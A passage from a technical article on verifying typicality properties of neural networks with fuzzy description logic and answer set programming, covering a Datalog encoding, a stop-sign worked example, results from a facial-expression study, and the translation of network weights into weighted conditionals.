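eval(impl(A,B),X,n) :- conc(impl(A,B)),
    eval(A,X,V1), eval(B,X,V2), V1 <= V2.
eval(impl(A,B),X,V2) :- conc(impl(A,B)),
    eval(A,X,V1), eval(B,X,V2), V1 > V2.
```

The auxiliary predicate `min` relates two values to the smaller one. The last two rules define Gödel's implication, with n in place of 1. Using Łukasiewicz's logic instead requires changing only these arithmetic conditions.

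### Finding the typical cases

A typical element has the highest degree that any stimulus reaches. The obvious way to find it is to compare every stimulus with every other, which for the 1,194 images of the facial-expression test set would mean about 1.4 million comparisons. The program avoids this by working with the n + 1 possible degrees. In slightly simplified form, its rules are:

```
someval(A,V) :- eval(A,X,V), conc(t(A)).
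hasval_geq(A,V) :- someval(A,V).
hasval_geq(A,V) :- hasval_geq(A,V+1), val(V).
hasmaxval(A,n) :- someval(A,n).
hasmaxval(A,V) :- someval(A,V), V < n, not hasval_geq(A,V+1).
```

`someval(A,V)` means that some stimulus has degree V in A. `hasval_geq(A,V)` means that some stimulus has degree V or higher in A. The engine derives it from the degrees that occur, stepping down one value at a time. A degree V is the maximum if it occurs and no stimulus has degree V + 1 or higher. The top value n needs its own rule because there is no higher value to rule out.

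With the maximum known, the remaining rules are short:

```
typical(X,C) :- conc(t(C)), eval(C,X,N), N != 0, hasmaxval(C,N).
eval(t(A),X,n) :- ind(X), conc(t(A)), typical(X,A).
eval(t(A),X,0) :- ind(X), conc(t(A)), not typical(X,A).
```

The condition `N != 0` ensures that an empty class has no typical members. These rules implement the crisp definition of T(C), in which a typical element belongs to T(C) with degree 1. For the graded definition, the second rule would copy the stimulus's degree in A instead of writing n. Alviano, Bartoli and colleagues (2024), in *A preferential interpretation of MultiLayer Perceptrons in a conditional logic with typicality*, report that they adapted the program easily.

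The verdict comes from the last group of rules:

```
fname(Name) :- formula(Name,F,Val).
notok(X,Name) :- formula(Name,F,Val), ind(X),
    eval(F,X,V), V < Val.
notok(Name) :- notok(X,Name).
ok(Name) :- fname(Name), not notok(Name).
```

A stimulus is a counterexample if the formula's degree on it is below the threshold. The two-place `notok` identifies each counterexample by number, the one-place `notok` means that at least one exists, and `ok` means that there are none.

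### Why the negation is harmless

The program uses `not` in three places, and one of them prevents the program from being stratified. The degree of `t(A)` depends on `not typical`, and `typical` depends on `eval`, the predicate that the rule defines, so the predicates cannot be arranged in layers.

The loop is between predicates, not individual atoms. Atoms about `t(s)` depend on atoms about `s`, but never the reverse, so an engine can settle the simplest concepts first and work up to the compound ones. Bartoli and colleagues rely on this property, called weak stratification. It gives the program exactly one answer set (they use the older name, stable model), which corresponds to the table of rounded activations together with everything computed from it.

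The engine therefore derives exactly one of `ok` and `notok` for each property, and there are no alternatives to search through. An ASP system is still a reasonable choice for this task. Krötzsch, in *Modern Datalog*, counts the grounder inside Clingo among the most capable Datalog systems, since grounding an answer set program is largely a Datalog computation.

### The program on the stop-sign table

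For the property T(S) ⊑ R ≥ 4/5, written above as `q1`, the engine first derives the degrees of the two simple concepts:

```
eval(s,1,5)  eval(s,2,5)  eval(s,3,4)  eval(s,4,2)  eval(s,5,0)
eval(r,1,5)  eval(r,2,3)  eval(r,3,1)  eval(r,4,5)  eval(r,5,1)
```

Next it looks for the highest degree of S:

```
someval(s,5)  someval(s,4)  someval(s,2)  someval(s,0)
hasval_geq(s,5)  hasval_geq(s,4)  hasval_geq(s,3)
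hasval_geq(s,2)  hasval_geq(s,1)  hasval_geq(s,0)
hasmaxval(s,5)
```

No photograph has degree 3 or 1 in S, so `hasval_geq(s,3)` and `hasval_geq(s,1)` come from stepping down. Degree 4 is not the maximum, because `hasval_geq(s,5)` blocks the rule that would make it so. Two photographs have degree 5:

```
typical(1,s)  typical(2,s)
eval(t(s),1,5)  eval(t(s),2,5)
eval(t(s),3,0)  eval(t(s),4,0)  eval(t(s),5,0)
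```

The engine then evaluates the implication on each photograph:

```
eval(impl(t(s),r),1,5)
eval(impl(t(s),r),2,3)
eval(impl(t(s),r),3,5)
eval(impl(t(s),r),4,5)
eval(impl(t(s),r),5,5)
```

The last three photographs are not typical, so the implication is fully true of them whatever their colour. For x2 the value is 3, which is below the threshold of 4:

```
notok(2,q1)
notok(q1)
```

The property fails, and the counterexample is x2, a photograph whose raw activation for redness was 0.64. The network may classify washed-out signs as perfectly clear stop signs, or the unit for redness may respond too weakly in poor light. The program cannot determine which explanation is correct, but it identifies a single photograph for the user to examine.

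Checking the property about faded stop signs, T(S ⊓ F) ⊑ R ≥ 3/5, uses the other rule for the maximum. The degrees of `and(s,f)` on the five photographs are 0, 1, 4, 0 and 0. None of them reaches 5, so the engine cannot derive `hasval_geq(and(s,f),5)`. The rule's negated condition therefore holds, and the maximum is 4. The engine reports x3 as the counterexample.

One run can check many properties. If the user enters T(S) ⊑ R with each threshold from 1/5 to 5/5 under a separate name, the engine derives `ok` for the first three and `notok` for the last two, so the highest threshold at which the property holds is 3/5. A lower bound must hold on every stimulus, but an upper bound such as T(S) ⊑ R ≤ 3/5 needs only one stimulus on which the implication has value 3/5 or less, such as x2.

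T can also appear on the right of an inclusion, which lets us check the converse. R ⊓ G ⊑ T(S) means that whatever is red and octagonal is a typical stop sign. It has value 0 on the table, because x3 is red and octagonal to degree 1/5 but is not a typical stop sign at all. T(R ⊓ G) ⊑ T(S) has value 1, because x1, the clearest red octagon, is a typical stop sign.

### Probabilities for properties with exceptions

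A failed property may have one mild exception or a hundred severe ones. To distinguish such cases, Bartoli and colleagues add a probability, using Lotfi Zadeh's definition for events that can hold to a degree. If $p(x)$ is the probability of meeting stimulus $x$, the probability of a concept is its average degree:

$$P(C) = \sum_{x \in \Delta} C(x)\,p(x)$$

Conditional probability then takes its usual form, $P(D \mid C) = P(C \sqcap D)/P(C)$, as long as $P(C)$ is above 0. If every stimulus is equally likely, this becomes a ratio of sizes, where the size of a concept is the sum of its degrees over the record:

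$$P(D \mid C) = \frac{\sum_{x} (C \sqcap D)(x)}{\sum_{x} C(x)}$$

When all degrees are 0 or 1, the formula gives the fraction of members of C that are also in D, as ordinary conditional probability does.

For a typicality concept under the crisp definition, the size of T(C) is the number of typical elements, and the numerator is the sum of their degrees in D. Two rules compute them with aggregates, which are expressions that count or add up over a set of derived atoms. Slightly shortened, they are:

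```
numtyp(A,N) :- N = #count{ X : typical(X,A) }, conc(t(A)).
condprob(Q,P) :- formula(Q,impl(t(A),B),_), numtyp(A,N),
    W = #sum{ V,X : eval(B,X,V), typical(X,A) },
    P = 1000*W/N.
```

The sum runs over pairs of a degree and a stimulus because an aggregate works on a set, so summing degrees alone would count two equally red photographs only once. The factor of 1000 preserves three decimal places in whole-number arithmetic. For T(S) and R, W is 5 + 3 = 8 and N is 2, so P is 4000. The degrees run from 0 to n rather than from 0 to 1, so P must still be divided by n, which gives 800, or 0.800. The program keeps its single answer set because its aggregates range only over atoms whose truth values are already determined. Without that restriction, aggregates could bring back the problem that negation raised.

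The same calculation for all stop signs, typical or not, weights each photograph by its degree in S:

$$P(R \mid S) = \frac{1 + \frac35 + \frac15 + \frac25 + 0}{1 + 1 + \frac45 + \frac25 + 0} = \frac{11}{16} \approx 0.69$$

$P(R \mid T(S)) = 0.8$ means that typical stop signs are red to degree 4/5 on average, even though the property with threshold 4/5 fails. The property would still fail if x2 had no redness, but the probability would be 0.5. It would also fail if the record had 99 fully red typical stop signs beside x2, and the probability would then be 0.996.

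$P(R \mid S) = 0.69$ describes the class as a whole and reflects the fact that the stop signs other than x3 are mostly red. The strict property S ⊑ R does not reflect this, because x3 alone determines its value of 1/5. The probability is lower than 0.8 mainly because x3 is a fairly clear stop sign with little red in it, so the gap between 0.69 and 0.8 shows how far the typical cases differ from the whole class.

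Neither number can replace the check. If one of a hundred typical stop signs had no red and the rest were fully red, the probability would be 0.99. A user who saw only that figure would miss a severe exception that `notok` identifies by number. A threshold on the probability, such as $P(D \mid T(C)) \ge 0.9$, also reintroduces the counting that Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor rejected, so Cautious Monotonicity can fail as it did in the aviary example.

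The conditional probabilities of "red" and "not red" given $S$ can also add up to more than 1. On the table, $P(\neg R \mid S)$ is 6/16, so the two add up to 17/16. The excess comes from x3, which is a stop sign to degree 4/5. Taking the minimum gives x3 a share of 1/5 for "red" and 4/5 for "not red", which total 1, but x3 adds only 4/5 to the denominator. This cannot happen with crisp T(S), because each typical element has degree 1 and its shares of "red" and "not red" add up to exactly 1. For classes with many intermediate degrees, $P(D \mid C)$ is better read as a measure of overlap than as a frequency.

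Equal probabilities also assume that the recorded inputs are equally common in use. If signs like x1 made up nine tenths of the clear stop signs on a road and signs like x2 one tenth, $P(R \mid T(S))$ would be 0.96 there. Developers often rebalance a test set by dropping common images and adding altered copies of rare ones, and each such change alters how much each kind of image counts toward these probabilities.

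### What a positive answer guarantees

The inclusion holds in the table of rounded activations if the engine derives `ok`, and fails there if it derives `notok`. Bartoli and colleagues state that one can prove this correspondence in the same way as for their earlier ASP encoding. The correspondence is exact, so the check raises no false alarms and misses no counterexamples within the table.

Rounding weakens the guarantee about the original numbers by a known amount. If D has its own unit and T(C) ⊑ D ≥ k/n holds under the crisp definition, with k at least 1, then every stimulus that counts as typical has a raw activation for D above (2k − 1)/(2n). Passing a threshold of 4/5 therefore guarantees a raw activation above 0.7 when n = 5 and above 0.75 when n = 10.

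An `ok` can also be vacuous when no stimulus has a positive degree in C after rounding. The denominator in the probability rule is then 0, so Clingo skips the undefined division. This case is recognizable because the property gets an `ok` but no probability.

The answer also depends on the Datalog engine being correct. Krötzsch knows of no effort to verify an entire practical Datalog system, since such systems are complex and highly optimised. He points to work on certifying individual results with a checker written in the proof assistant Lean. That approach would suit a short program like this one.

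The guarantee is narrow in scope, but it covers any network whose activations one can read and scale to the range from 0 to 1. In a network with feedback connections, activations can keep changing after the input arrives, so Alviano and colleagues assume that the network settles into a stationary state on each stimulus and record that state. Scaling needs care when units have no upper limit. Dividing by the largest recorded activation means that one new stimulus with a larger activation changes the degrees of all the other stimuli.

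The guarantee covers only the recorded inputs. *From Common Sense Reasoning to Neural Network Models* (Bartoli, Botta and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from a small network that recognises happy faces from 17 yes-or-no features. A check of all 131,072 combinations of features found 1,446 typical cases of happiness, four of which violated the property under test. None of the four occurred in the data set, so a check on those images could not have found them.

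Whether checking recorded inputs is enough depends on what the user wants to know. Alviano and colleagues expect the recorded stimuli to be a good sample of the real world, whereas a check of every combination gives equal weight to combinations that may never occur. Someone who wants to know how a network handles the faces it will be given in use may reasonably ignore four patterns of muscle movement that no face in the data showed, but someone worried about deliberately constructed inputs cannot ignore them. Covering all inputs is also much harder in general. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) proves that deciding whether a set of if-then rules holds for a network is co-NP-complete, so no known method does it efficiently in every case, while checking a record takes polynomial time.

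### How the choice of stimuli affects the answer

Removing photographs from the stop-sign table changes the verdict on T(S) ⊑ R ≥ 4/5 back and forth:

| Photographs in the record | Typical stop signs | Their lowest redness | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2, x3, x4, x5 | x1, x2 | 3/5 | fails |
| x1, x3, x4, x5 | x1 | 1 | holds |
| x3, x4, x5 | x3 | 1/5 | fails |
| x4, x5 | x4 | 1 | holds |

The network is the same in all four rows. The verdict changes because each removal takes away a counterexample or makes other photographs count as typical cases.

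The effect of adding a stimulus depends on its degree in the class. A stimulus whose degree is below the current maximum doesn't change the verdict. One that ties with the maximum joins the typical cases and can turn `ok` into `notok`, but not the reverse. One that exceeds the maximum replaces all the typical cases and can change the verdict either way. For example, the property about faded stop signs fails because of x3, whose degree in S ⊓ F is 4/5. A sixth photograph that is a stop sign to degree 1, faded to degree 1 and red to degree 3/5 would replace x3 and make the property hold.

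No degree can exceed 1, so once a stimulus in the record has a degree that rounds to 1, enlarging the record can add typical cases but never remove any, and every counterexample is permanent. With n = 5, x2 will refute T(S) ⊑ R ≥ 4/5 in any larger record, even one that contained every possible photograph. A positive answer can still be overturned, because the next photograph could tie with x1 and x2 and contain no red.

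This also shows which stimuli are worth adding. A thousand random street scenes would mostly score low for S and leave the verdict unchanged. A more demanding test would add inputs that score at the very top of the class but differ from the existing typical cases in the feature under test, such as stop signs at dusk, under snow or behind a dirty windscreen. If the tester chooses the stimuli after seeing which ones are counterexamples, an `ok` means little, because leaving out x2 is enough to get one.

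## What the facial-expression study found

The main experiment with the Datalog method uses a network that classifies the emotion on a photographed face. Its inputs are 17 numbers for how strongly various facial muscles are contracted, rather than the photograph itself, so each input already has a name that can be used to state a property. Bartoli used this setup in a 2022 University of Turin thesis, *A typicality based interpretation of neural networks*. Bartoli and colleagues published the experiment the same year, and Alviano and colleagues gave fuller results in their 2024 journal article.

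### From photographs to properties

The photographs come from RAF-DB, a collection of almost 30,000 faces, each labelled with one basic emotion or a combination of two. Bartoli and colleagues kept images whose only label was surprise, fear, happiness or anger. Some of these classes were much larger than others, so they dropped images from the large ones and added altered copies, such as rotated or mirrored versions, to the small ones. Adding the copies increased the set from 4,283 images to 5,975.

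The program OpenFace 2.0 then measured the action units in each image. Action units are the elementary movements listed in the Facial Action Coding System, a standard catalogue for describing faces. For example, action unit 12 (au12) pulls up the corners of the lips. Human coders grade each movement on five levels of intensity or mark it absent, and the researchers rescaled OpenFace's output to resemble the distribution human coders would produce. They chose n = 5 to match the five intensity levels.

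The network has hidden layers of 1,800, 1,200 and 600 units and a softmax output for the four emotions, with about 2.9 million weights and biases in total. Its F1 score was 0.744 out of 1. This measure combines the share of a class's members that the network identifies with the share of its predictions of that class that are correct. Alviano and colleagues attribute the score to the modest quality of the data, and say they left out the other emotions to keep accuracy reasonable.

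Neither paper gives running times for the check. The size of the Datalog program grows in proportion to the product of the number of images, the number of recorded units and n. With 1,194 test images, 17 inputs and four outputs, that product is only about 125,000.

Bartoli and colleagues based the properties on a table linking emotions to action units in *Selection for universal facial emotion* (Waller, Cray and Burrows, 2008). That anatomical study found that all 18 cadavers examined had the muscles essential for the universal expressions, although some lacked other facial muscles. A property built from the table therefore expresses what psychologists expect an emotion to look like. These expectations are open to dispute, and *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviews the difficulties of inferring emotion from facial movements. A failed property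 may therefore reflect a wrong expectation rather than an error by the network.

### Results for the four emotions

Each row below gives a property of the form T(emotion) ⊑ F ≥ k/5, and the last four columns show the number of counterexamples at each threshold. The movements are raising the inner brow (au1), raising the outer brow (au2), lowering the brow (au4), raising the upper eyelid (au5), raising the cheeks (au6), tightening the eyelids (au7), pulling the lip corners up (au12), dimpling the cheeks (au14), pulling the lip corners down (au15), stretching the lips (au20), tightening the lips (au23) and dropping the jaw (au26).

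| Emotion | F | Typical cases | ≥ 1/5 | ≥ 2/5 | ≥ 3/5 | ≥ 4/5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| happiness | au12 | 255 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 35 |
| happiness | au6 ⊔ au12 | 255 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 32 |
| happiness | au6 ⊓ au12 | 255 | 6 | 15 | 23 | 98 |
| happiness | au1 ⊔ au6 ⊔ au12 ⊔ au14 | 255 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 22 |
| surprise | au1 ⊔ au2 ⊔ au5 | 294 | 54 | 66 | 79 | 140 |
| surprise | au1 ⊔ au5 ⊔ au15 ⊔ au20 ⊔ au26 | 294 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 59 |
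| fear | au1 ⊔ au2 ⊔ au4 ⊔ au5 | 45 | 7 | 9 | 10 | 21 |
| fear | au1 ⊔ au2 ⊔ au4 ⊔ au5 ⊔ au20 ⊔ au26 | 45 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 9 |
| anger | au4 ⊔ au5 ⊔ au7 ⊔ au23 | 212 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 44 |

Happiness gives the clearest result. All 255 typical cases show raised lip corners (au12) to degree 2/5 or more, and all but one reach 3/5. The exception is also a counterexample to au6 ⊔ au12, so it shows raised cheeks (au6) to less than 3/5 as well. It is no longer a counterexample when au1 (raised inner brow) and au14 (dimple) are added to the formula, so it must show at least one of these to degree 3/5 or more.

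Comparing rows also shows how often each part of a smile is missing. At the 4/5 threshold, 35 typical cases lack strongly raised lip corners, 32 of those also lack strongly raised cheeks, and 98 lack at least one of the two, so 95 lack strongly raised cheeks. More than a third of the network's clearest happy faces therefore lack strongly raised cheeks, and about one in seven lack strongly raised lip corners.

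Bartoli and colleagues report a conditional probability of au12 given T(happiness) above 4/5, despite the 35 counterexamples at that threshold. Both can be true because 34 of the 35 images miss the threshold by a single step. Based on the counts alone, the average degree of au12 is between 0.77 and 0.94.

Surprise fits the expectations less well. Of its 294 typical cases, 54 show no raised brow or upper eyelid after rounding. At least 52 of these show mouth or jaw movement, since only two images violate the second formula for surprise at the lowest threshold. The network may have learned to treat an open mouth as enough to indicate surprise. But a typical case is any image with a high output for surprise, whatever its label, so some of the 54 may be misclassified. OpenFace may also have missed a raised brow. Neither paper breaks the counterexamples down by label or describes the images.

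Alviano and colleagues tested strict versions of the happiness properties for au12 alone and for the four-movement formula, and both fail even at 1/5. This contrast may make the conditional property look more useful than it is, because under the fuzzy semantics an output of 0.11 for happiness rounds to 1/5. An unsmiling face that the network confidently classifies as angry can therefore refute the strict property if the network also gives happiness a small softmax output. A fairer comparison would test every image for which happiness is the highest output, but the papers do not report one.

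"Typical" is also a broad term in this experiment. The softmax outputs add up to 1, so no image can be typical of two emotions, and the table's typical cases cover 806 different images, about two thirds of the test set. The ordering therefore does little more than pick out the network's confident answers.

### A second network, checked in both ways

Alviano and colleagues also trained a smaller network to separate happiness from the other emotions, to compare the check on recorded inputs with entailment from the weights. It has hidden layers of 50 and 25 units and reached an F1 score of 0.831 on a set of 8,835 images that needed no altered copies. The network has 17 inputs with six degrees each, so the solver's search space was $6^{17}$ combinations, about 17 trillion. The recorded test set had 2,651 images, of which 390 were typical cases of happiness.

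| Typical happy faces show | On the test images | Over all rounded inputs |
|---|---|---|
| au1 ⊔ au6 ⊔ au12 ⊔ au14 | holds at 3/5, fails at 4/5 | holds at 1/5, fails at 4/5, no answer at 2/5 or 3/5 |
| au6 ⊔ au12 | holds at 3/5, fails at 4/5 | holds at 1/5, fails at 3/5 |

For the first property, the solver found the counterexample at 4/5 in seconds and proved the property at 1/5 in minutes, but after hours of running it gave no answer for the two thresholds in between. Alviano and colleagues explain that a low threshold restricts the search for a counterexample much more than a high one. At 1/5, all four movements must be absent, whereas at 3/5 each can take any of three values.

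The two methods give different results for the second property. At 3/5, it holds on every test image, but the solver found an input that breaks it. The four exceptions described earlier, from a smaller network with yes-or-no inputs, involved the same pair of movements. Alviano, Bartoli and colleagues (2023), in *A Conditional and Multi-preferential Approach to Verification and Explanation*, consider such exceptions tolerable if the data represent the real world well and a violation would not do too much harm.

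A user can also exclude inputs that seem impossible. Alviano and colleagues assumed that a happy face never shows a wrinkled nose (au9), raised upper lip (au10) or raised chin (au17), and fixed all three at 0. This cut the number of inputs by a factor of 216. The solver could then prove the first property at 3/5 and the second at 2/5, although it still took hours. The proofs don't cover faces that show any of these movements.

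When the researchers trained the network on OpenFace's original intensities, which are generally lower, the first property held at 1/5 but failed at 2/5 over all inputs. A threshold such as 3/5 is therefore meaningful only for intensities rescaled in the same way. A network with a single hidden layer of eight units gave similar accuracy, and the solver could check the same properties for it in a few seconds. The researchers had chosen the larger network to match the sizes in their earlier solver tests, so reaching this accuracy did not require a network that took hours to check.

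A search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no application to other data or to larger networks. *Verifying Properties of a MultiLayer Network for the Recognition of Basic Emotions*, a 2024 extended abstract by Alviano, Bartoli and colleagues, presents the same experiments again. *A framework for Conditional Reasoning in Answer Set Programming* (2025) instead evaluates typicality statements over the answer sets of a logic program. The empirical evidence for checking recorded inputs therefore comes mainly from one kind of data, with 17 inputs whose meanings were known in advance.

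### Properties of the network or of the photographs

Alviano and colleagues say they check these properties to understand what the network has learned about how an emotion relates to facial movements. The results on test images cannot fully establish this, because action units are inputs. The value of au12 comes from the photograph, and the network only determines which photographs count as typical.

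Suppose that in each photograph of a set, the cheeks are raised exactly as much as the lip corners. One network computes happiness from the lip corners alone, and another applies the same function to the cheeks alone. Both networks give identical outputs on every photograph, so the check gives them the same verdict on every property. It would confirm that typical happy faces have raised lip corners even for the second network, which ignores the lips. Real action units are less closely correlated, but smiling does tend to raise the cheeks.

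The papers don't report two simple measurements that would help to distinguish the network's behaviour from patterns in the data. One is to test the same property on all images *labelled* as happy, without using the network. If nearly all of them have au12 at 2/5 or more, any reasonably accurate classifier would pass. The other is to set au12 to 0 in the 255 typical cases, run the network again and see how far the output for happiness falls. This would take very little computation because the network has only 17 input numbers, though some of the altered inputs might describe faces that nobody could make.

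Rieger, Kollmann and colleagues (2020) examine more directly which features a network uses in *Verifying Deep Learning-based Decisions for Facial Expression Recognition*. They were concerned that an accurate network can still be biased towards irrelevant features. Their pipeline classifies a face, uses layer-wise relevance propagation to trace the decision back to individual pixels, and then measures the resulting relevance maps. These maps have their own problems, but they at least concern what contributed to the output.

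Entailment also partly answers the objection, because it covers combinations of movements that never occur together in photographs. For the smaller network, the solver proved that every typical happy input has au6 or au12 at 1/5 or more. Setting both to 0 in any such input must therefore lower its degree of happiness, at least in the rounded version of the network that the solver works with. The stronger claim, with the threshold at 3/5, holds for the photographs but not for all inputs, so unlike the first result it depends on which faces were in the test set. The larger four-emotion network has no comparable result.

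A property is more informative about an emotion if it is uncommon in other expressions. The longer formulas for surprise and fear share four of their movements (au1, au5, au20 and au26), and each requires just one movement from its list, so many faces with other expressions may satisfy them. If the share of other images that satisfy each formula is unknown, a low number of counterexamples could mean only that the formula is easy to satisfy.

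### Altered copies and missing baselines

At least 1,692 of the 5,975 images in the four-emotion experiment were altered copies. The 1,194 test images make up a fifth of the enlarged set, which suggests that the researchers added the copies before they split the data. Neither paper reports whether they kept all versions of a photograph on the same side of the split. In a purely random split, about four in five of the copies in the test set would have their originals outside it, most likely in the training data.

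Mirroring a face should leave its action units almost unchanged, so a mirrored copy of a training photograph would give the network nearly the same input again during testing. That could raise both the F1 score and the number of confident answers. Copies within the test set would also distort the counts, since one odd photograph could be counted as several counterexamples. This could affect fear the most, because it has only 45 typical cases and seven counterexamples to its shorter formula at 1/5. The happiness network doesn't have these problems because its data contained no altered copies.

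Bartoli and colleagues call their experiment a proof of concept, and it shows that the program runs on a real network and returns specific images to inspect. It does not compare the method with ordinary error analysis. For a property like T(happiness) ⊑ au12 ≥ 3/5, someone could find the same counterexample in a spreadsheet by keeping the rows with a happiness output above 0.9 and sorting them by au12. A logical language should help more when a user has many properties to check or combines typicality with several conditions, but the published results contain no such case where it revealed a fault that simpler methods had missed. One way to test this would be to train a network on data with a planted false cue, then compare how often users find the cue with the Datalog program and with a table of errors.

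## Reading the network's weights as a conditional knowledge base

Giordano and Theseider Dupré reason about inputs outside the record by translating the network's weights and biases into weighted conditionals, one for each connection.

### From connections to conditionals

Each unit has its own concept name, as in the check on recorded inputs. If unit $h$ sends its output to unit $i$ over a connection with weight $w$, the knowledge base contains the inclusion

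$$T(C_i) \sqsubseteq C_h \quad\text{with weight } w$$

Each conditional runs in the opposite direction to the signal. In a network for faces, for example, a signal may run from "raised lip corner" to "happiness", and the matching conditional is "typical cases of happiness show a raised lip corner". A positive weight makes the conditional plausible, and a negative weight makes it implausible.

The bias has no sending unit, so Giordano and Theseider Dupré follow the standard practice of treating it as the weight of a connection from an extra input that always equals 1. In the logic, the concept ⊤, to which everything belongs to degree 1, can represent this input. A unit C with weights 2 and −1 from inputs A and B and a bias of −0.1 then becomes three inclusions: T(C) ⊑ A with weight 2, T(C) ⊑ B with weight −1, and T(C) ⊑ ⊤ with weight −0.1.

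The translation produces no strict inclusions and no facts about individuals, but a user can add some, such as a rule that nothing is both red and blue.

In most conditional logics, a model of a knowledge base must satisfy every conditional in it, but a weighted conditional only adds to or subtracts from a score. Suppose unit C has a weight of 3 from A and 1 from B, and B's activation is always 1 minus A's. The score is highest when A is 1 and B is 0, so typical C-elements do not belong to B, even though T(C) ⊑ B has a positive weight. So one cannot simply read a network's properties off its weights.

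### How the weights rank individuals

Giordano (2021), in *From Weighted Conditionals of Multilayer Perceptrons to Gradual Argumentation and back*, illustrates the scores with birds and penguins:

| Inclusion | Weight |
|---|---|
| T(Bird) ⊑ Fly | +20 |
| T(Bird) ⊑ HasWings | +50 |
| T(Bird) ⊑ HasFeathers | +50 |
| T(Penguin) ⊑ Bird | +100 |
| T(Penguin) ⊑ Fly | −70 |
| T(Penguin) ⊑ Black | +50 |

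The score of an individual $x$ for concept $C_i$ is a weighted sum of its degrees in the concepts on the right-hand side, here written $D_h$:

$$W_i(x) = \begin{cases} \sum_h w_h\, D_h(x) & \text{if } C_i(x) > 0\\ -\infty & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The second case puts everything outside the class below all of its members.

Reddy is red, flies, and has wings and feathers, all to degree 1. Opus has wings and feathers to degree 1, is black to degree 0.8, and does not fly. As birds, Reddy scores 20 + 50 + 50 = 120 and Opus scores 100, so Reddy should be the more typical bird. The penguin score also depends on the degree to which each is a bird. If that degree is 1 for Reddy and 0.8 for Opus, Reddy scores 100 − 70 = 30 as a penguin, and Opus scores 80 + 40 = 120.

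### Faithful, coherent and φ-coherent models

Each individual now has both a score for a class and a degree of membership in it. The three kinds of model differ in how closely the score and the degree must agree.

| Kind of model | Requirement for each $C_i$ | Suitable activation functions |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | if $C_i(x) > C_i(y)$, then $W_i(x) > W_i(y)$ | non-decreasing, with values from 0 to 1, such as a step function |
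| Coherent | $C_i(x) > C_i(y)$ exactly when $W_i(x) > W_i(y)$ | strictly increasing, with values above 0 and at most 1, such as the sigmoid |
| φ-coherent | $C_i(x) = \varphi\big(\sum_h w_h D_h(x)\big)$ | any given function φ with values from 0 to 1 |

Giordano and Theseider Dupré introduced the coherent and faithful models, at first calling the faithful ones "weakly coherent", and Giordano added φ-coherence. A step function needs the faithful version because it can give two individuals with different scores, such as 2 and 5, the same degree.

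Suppose Reddy is a penguin to degree 0.2 and Opus to degree 0.8. With the bird degrees above, the model is coherent, because both rankings agree with the scores. If both are penguins to degree 0.8, the model is faithful but not coherent, because their scores still differ. If Reddy's degree rises to 0.9, the model is neither coherent nor faithful.

None of these models is φ-coherent for a single function φ, because Reddy as a bird and Opus as a penguin both have a score of 120 but have degrees of 1 and 0.8, respectively. Separate functions for Bird and Penguin could return these different degrees for the same score.

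Every coherent model is also faithful. A φ-coherent model is coherent if φ is strictly increasing and faithful if φ is non-decreasing, because such a function never reverses the order of two totals. Reddy and Opus show that the converse fails.

The knowledge base contains no activation function, so a property that holds in all its coherent models holds for every network with the same weights and any strictly increasing activation functions with values in the permitted range. Coherent entailment is therefore sound, but it is too weak for many questions about one particular network. Suppose an output unit adds up two hidden activations, and the hidden totals are 4 and 0 for one stimulus and 1.5 and 1.5 for another. With the sigmoid, the output totals are 1.48 and 1.64, so the second stimulus is more typical. With the flatter function $1/(1+e^{-u/10})$, they are 1.10 and 1.07, so the first is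 more typical. Coherent entailment leaves this order undetermined, and φ-coherence settles it by fixing the activation function.

### Stationary states

If $y_h$ stands for the degree of an individual in $C_h$, and the bias $b_i$ appears separately, the condition for φ-coherence becomes

$$y_i = \varphi\Big(\sum_h w_{ih}\, y_h + b_i\Big)$$

Unit $i$ computes its activation with this equation. An individual that satisfies the equation for every computing unit is a stationary state, meaning an assignment of activations that would stay the same if all the units recomputed their outputs. Conversely, any stationary state satisfies all the equations and can serve as an individual in a model. The φ-coherent models of the translated knowledge base are therefore the non-empty sets of stationary states. Input units have no equation because they have no incoming connections, so their values are free.

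In a feedforward network, the inputs determine every activation, so each choice of inputs leads to exactly one stationary state. Reasoning about all stationary states is therefore equivalent to reasoning about all inputs.

A network with cycles may have several stationary states for the same input. For example, a sigmoid unit with a connection to itself of weight 10 and a bias of −5 has three, at about 0.007, 0.5 and 0.993, and its starting value determines which one it reaches. With a weight of −10 and a bias of 5, the only stationary state is 0.5, but a unit that updates in discrete steps from any other starting value ends up alternating between about 0.007 and 0.993.

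φ-coherent models of a cyclic network can therefore include states that the network never reaches, and they leave out oscillations. This matters for conditional properties in particular, because an unreachable state with the highest degree in C would displace the reachable ones as the typical case.

### Rounding inside the network

To make entailment decidable, Giordano and Theseider Dupré replace φ with $\varphi_n$, which computes φ and rounds it to the nearest value in the truth space $C_n$. The cut points are the same as for recorded activations, but here every unit passes on its rounded value, so a rounding error in one layer changes the totals in the next.

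Suppose a hidden unit has an activation of 0.44 and feeds a sigmoid output unit with weight 10 and bias −3:

| | Hidden value | Output total | Sigmoid of the total | Output after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.44 | 1.4 | 0.80 | none |
| n = 1 | 0 | −3 | 0.05 | 0 |
| n = 5 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.8 |
| n = 10 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.7 |

With n = 1, rounding turns a fairly clear member of the class into a non-member. If the same output came from a record, it would be rounded only once, from 0.80 to 1, so the two methods can assign opposite degrees to the same input. With n = 5, the result stays near 0.8, partly because rounding the output happens to undo the error from the hidden unit. With n = 10, the result is slightly worse. A larger n reduces the largest possible error but does not improve the result for every input.

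Each input to a feedforward network still leads to exactly one set of rounded activations, but rounding can remove all stationary states from a cyclic network. For the unit with weight −10 and bias 5, the function $\varphi_5$ maps 0 and 0.2 to 1, 0.4 to 0.8, 0.6 to 0.2, and 0.8 and 1 to 0. No value maps to itself, so the knowledge base has no $\varphi_5$-coherent model, and every property follows from it vacuously. With n = 10, the stationary state at 0.5 returns.

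The choice of n also changes which inputs count as typical, as it does for recorded inputs, and this can change whether a property holds. Giordano and Theseider Dupré observed this in a small network trained to decide whether a robot fits a certain description. Some of its training examples were mislabeled, and it rejects some robots that do fit. The property "typical rejected robots do not fit the description" fails with n = 1, where every rejected robot counts as fully rejected, but holds with n = 5, where only the robots with the lowest outputs do.

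### How large the error can become

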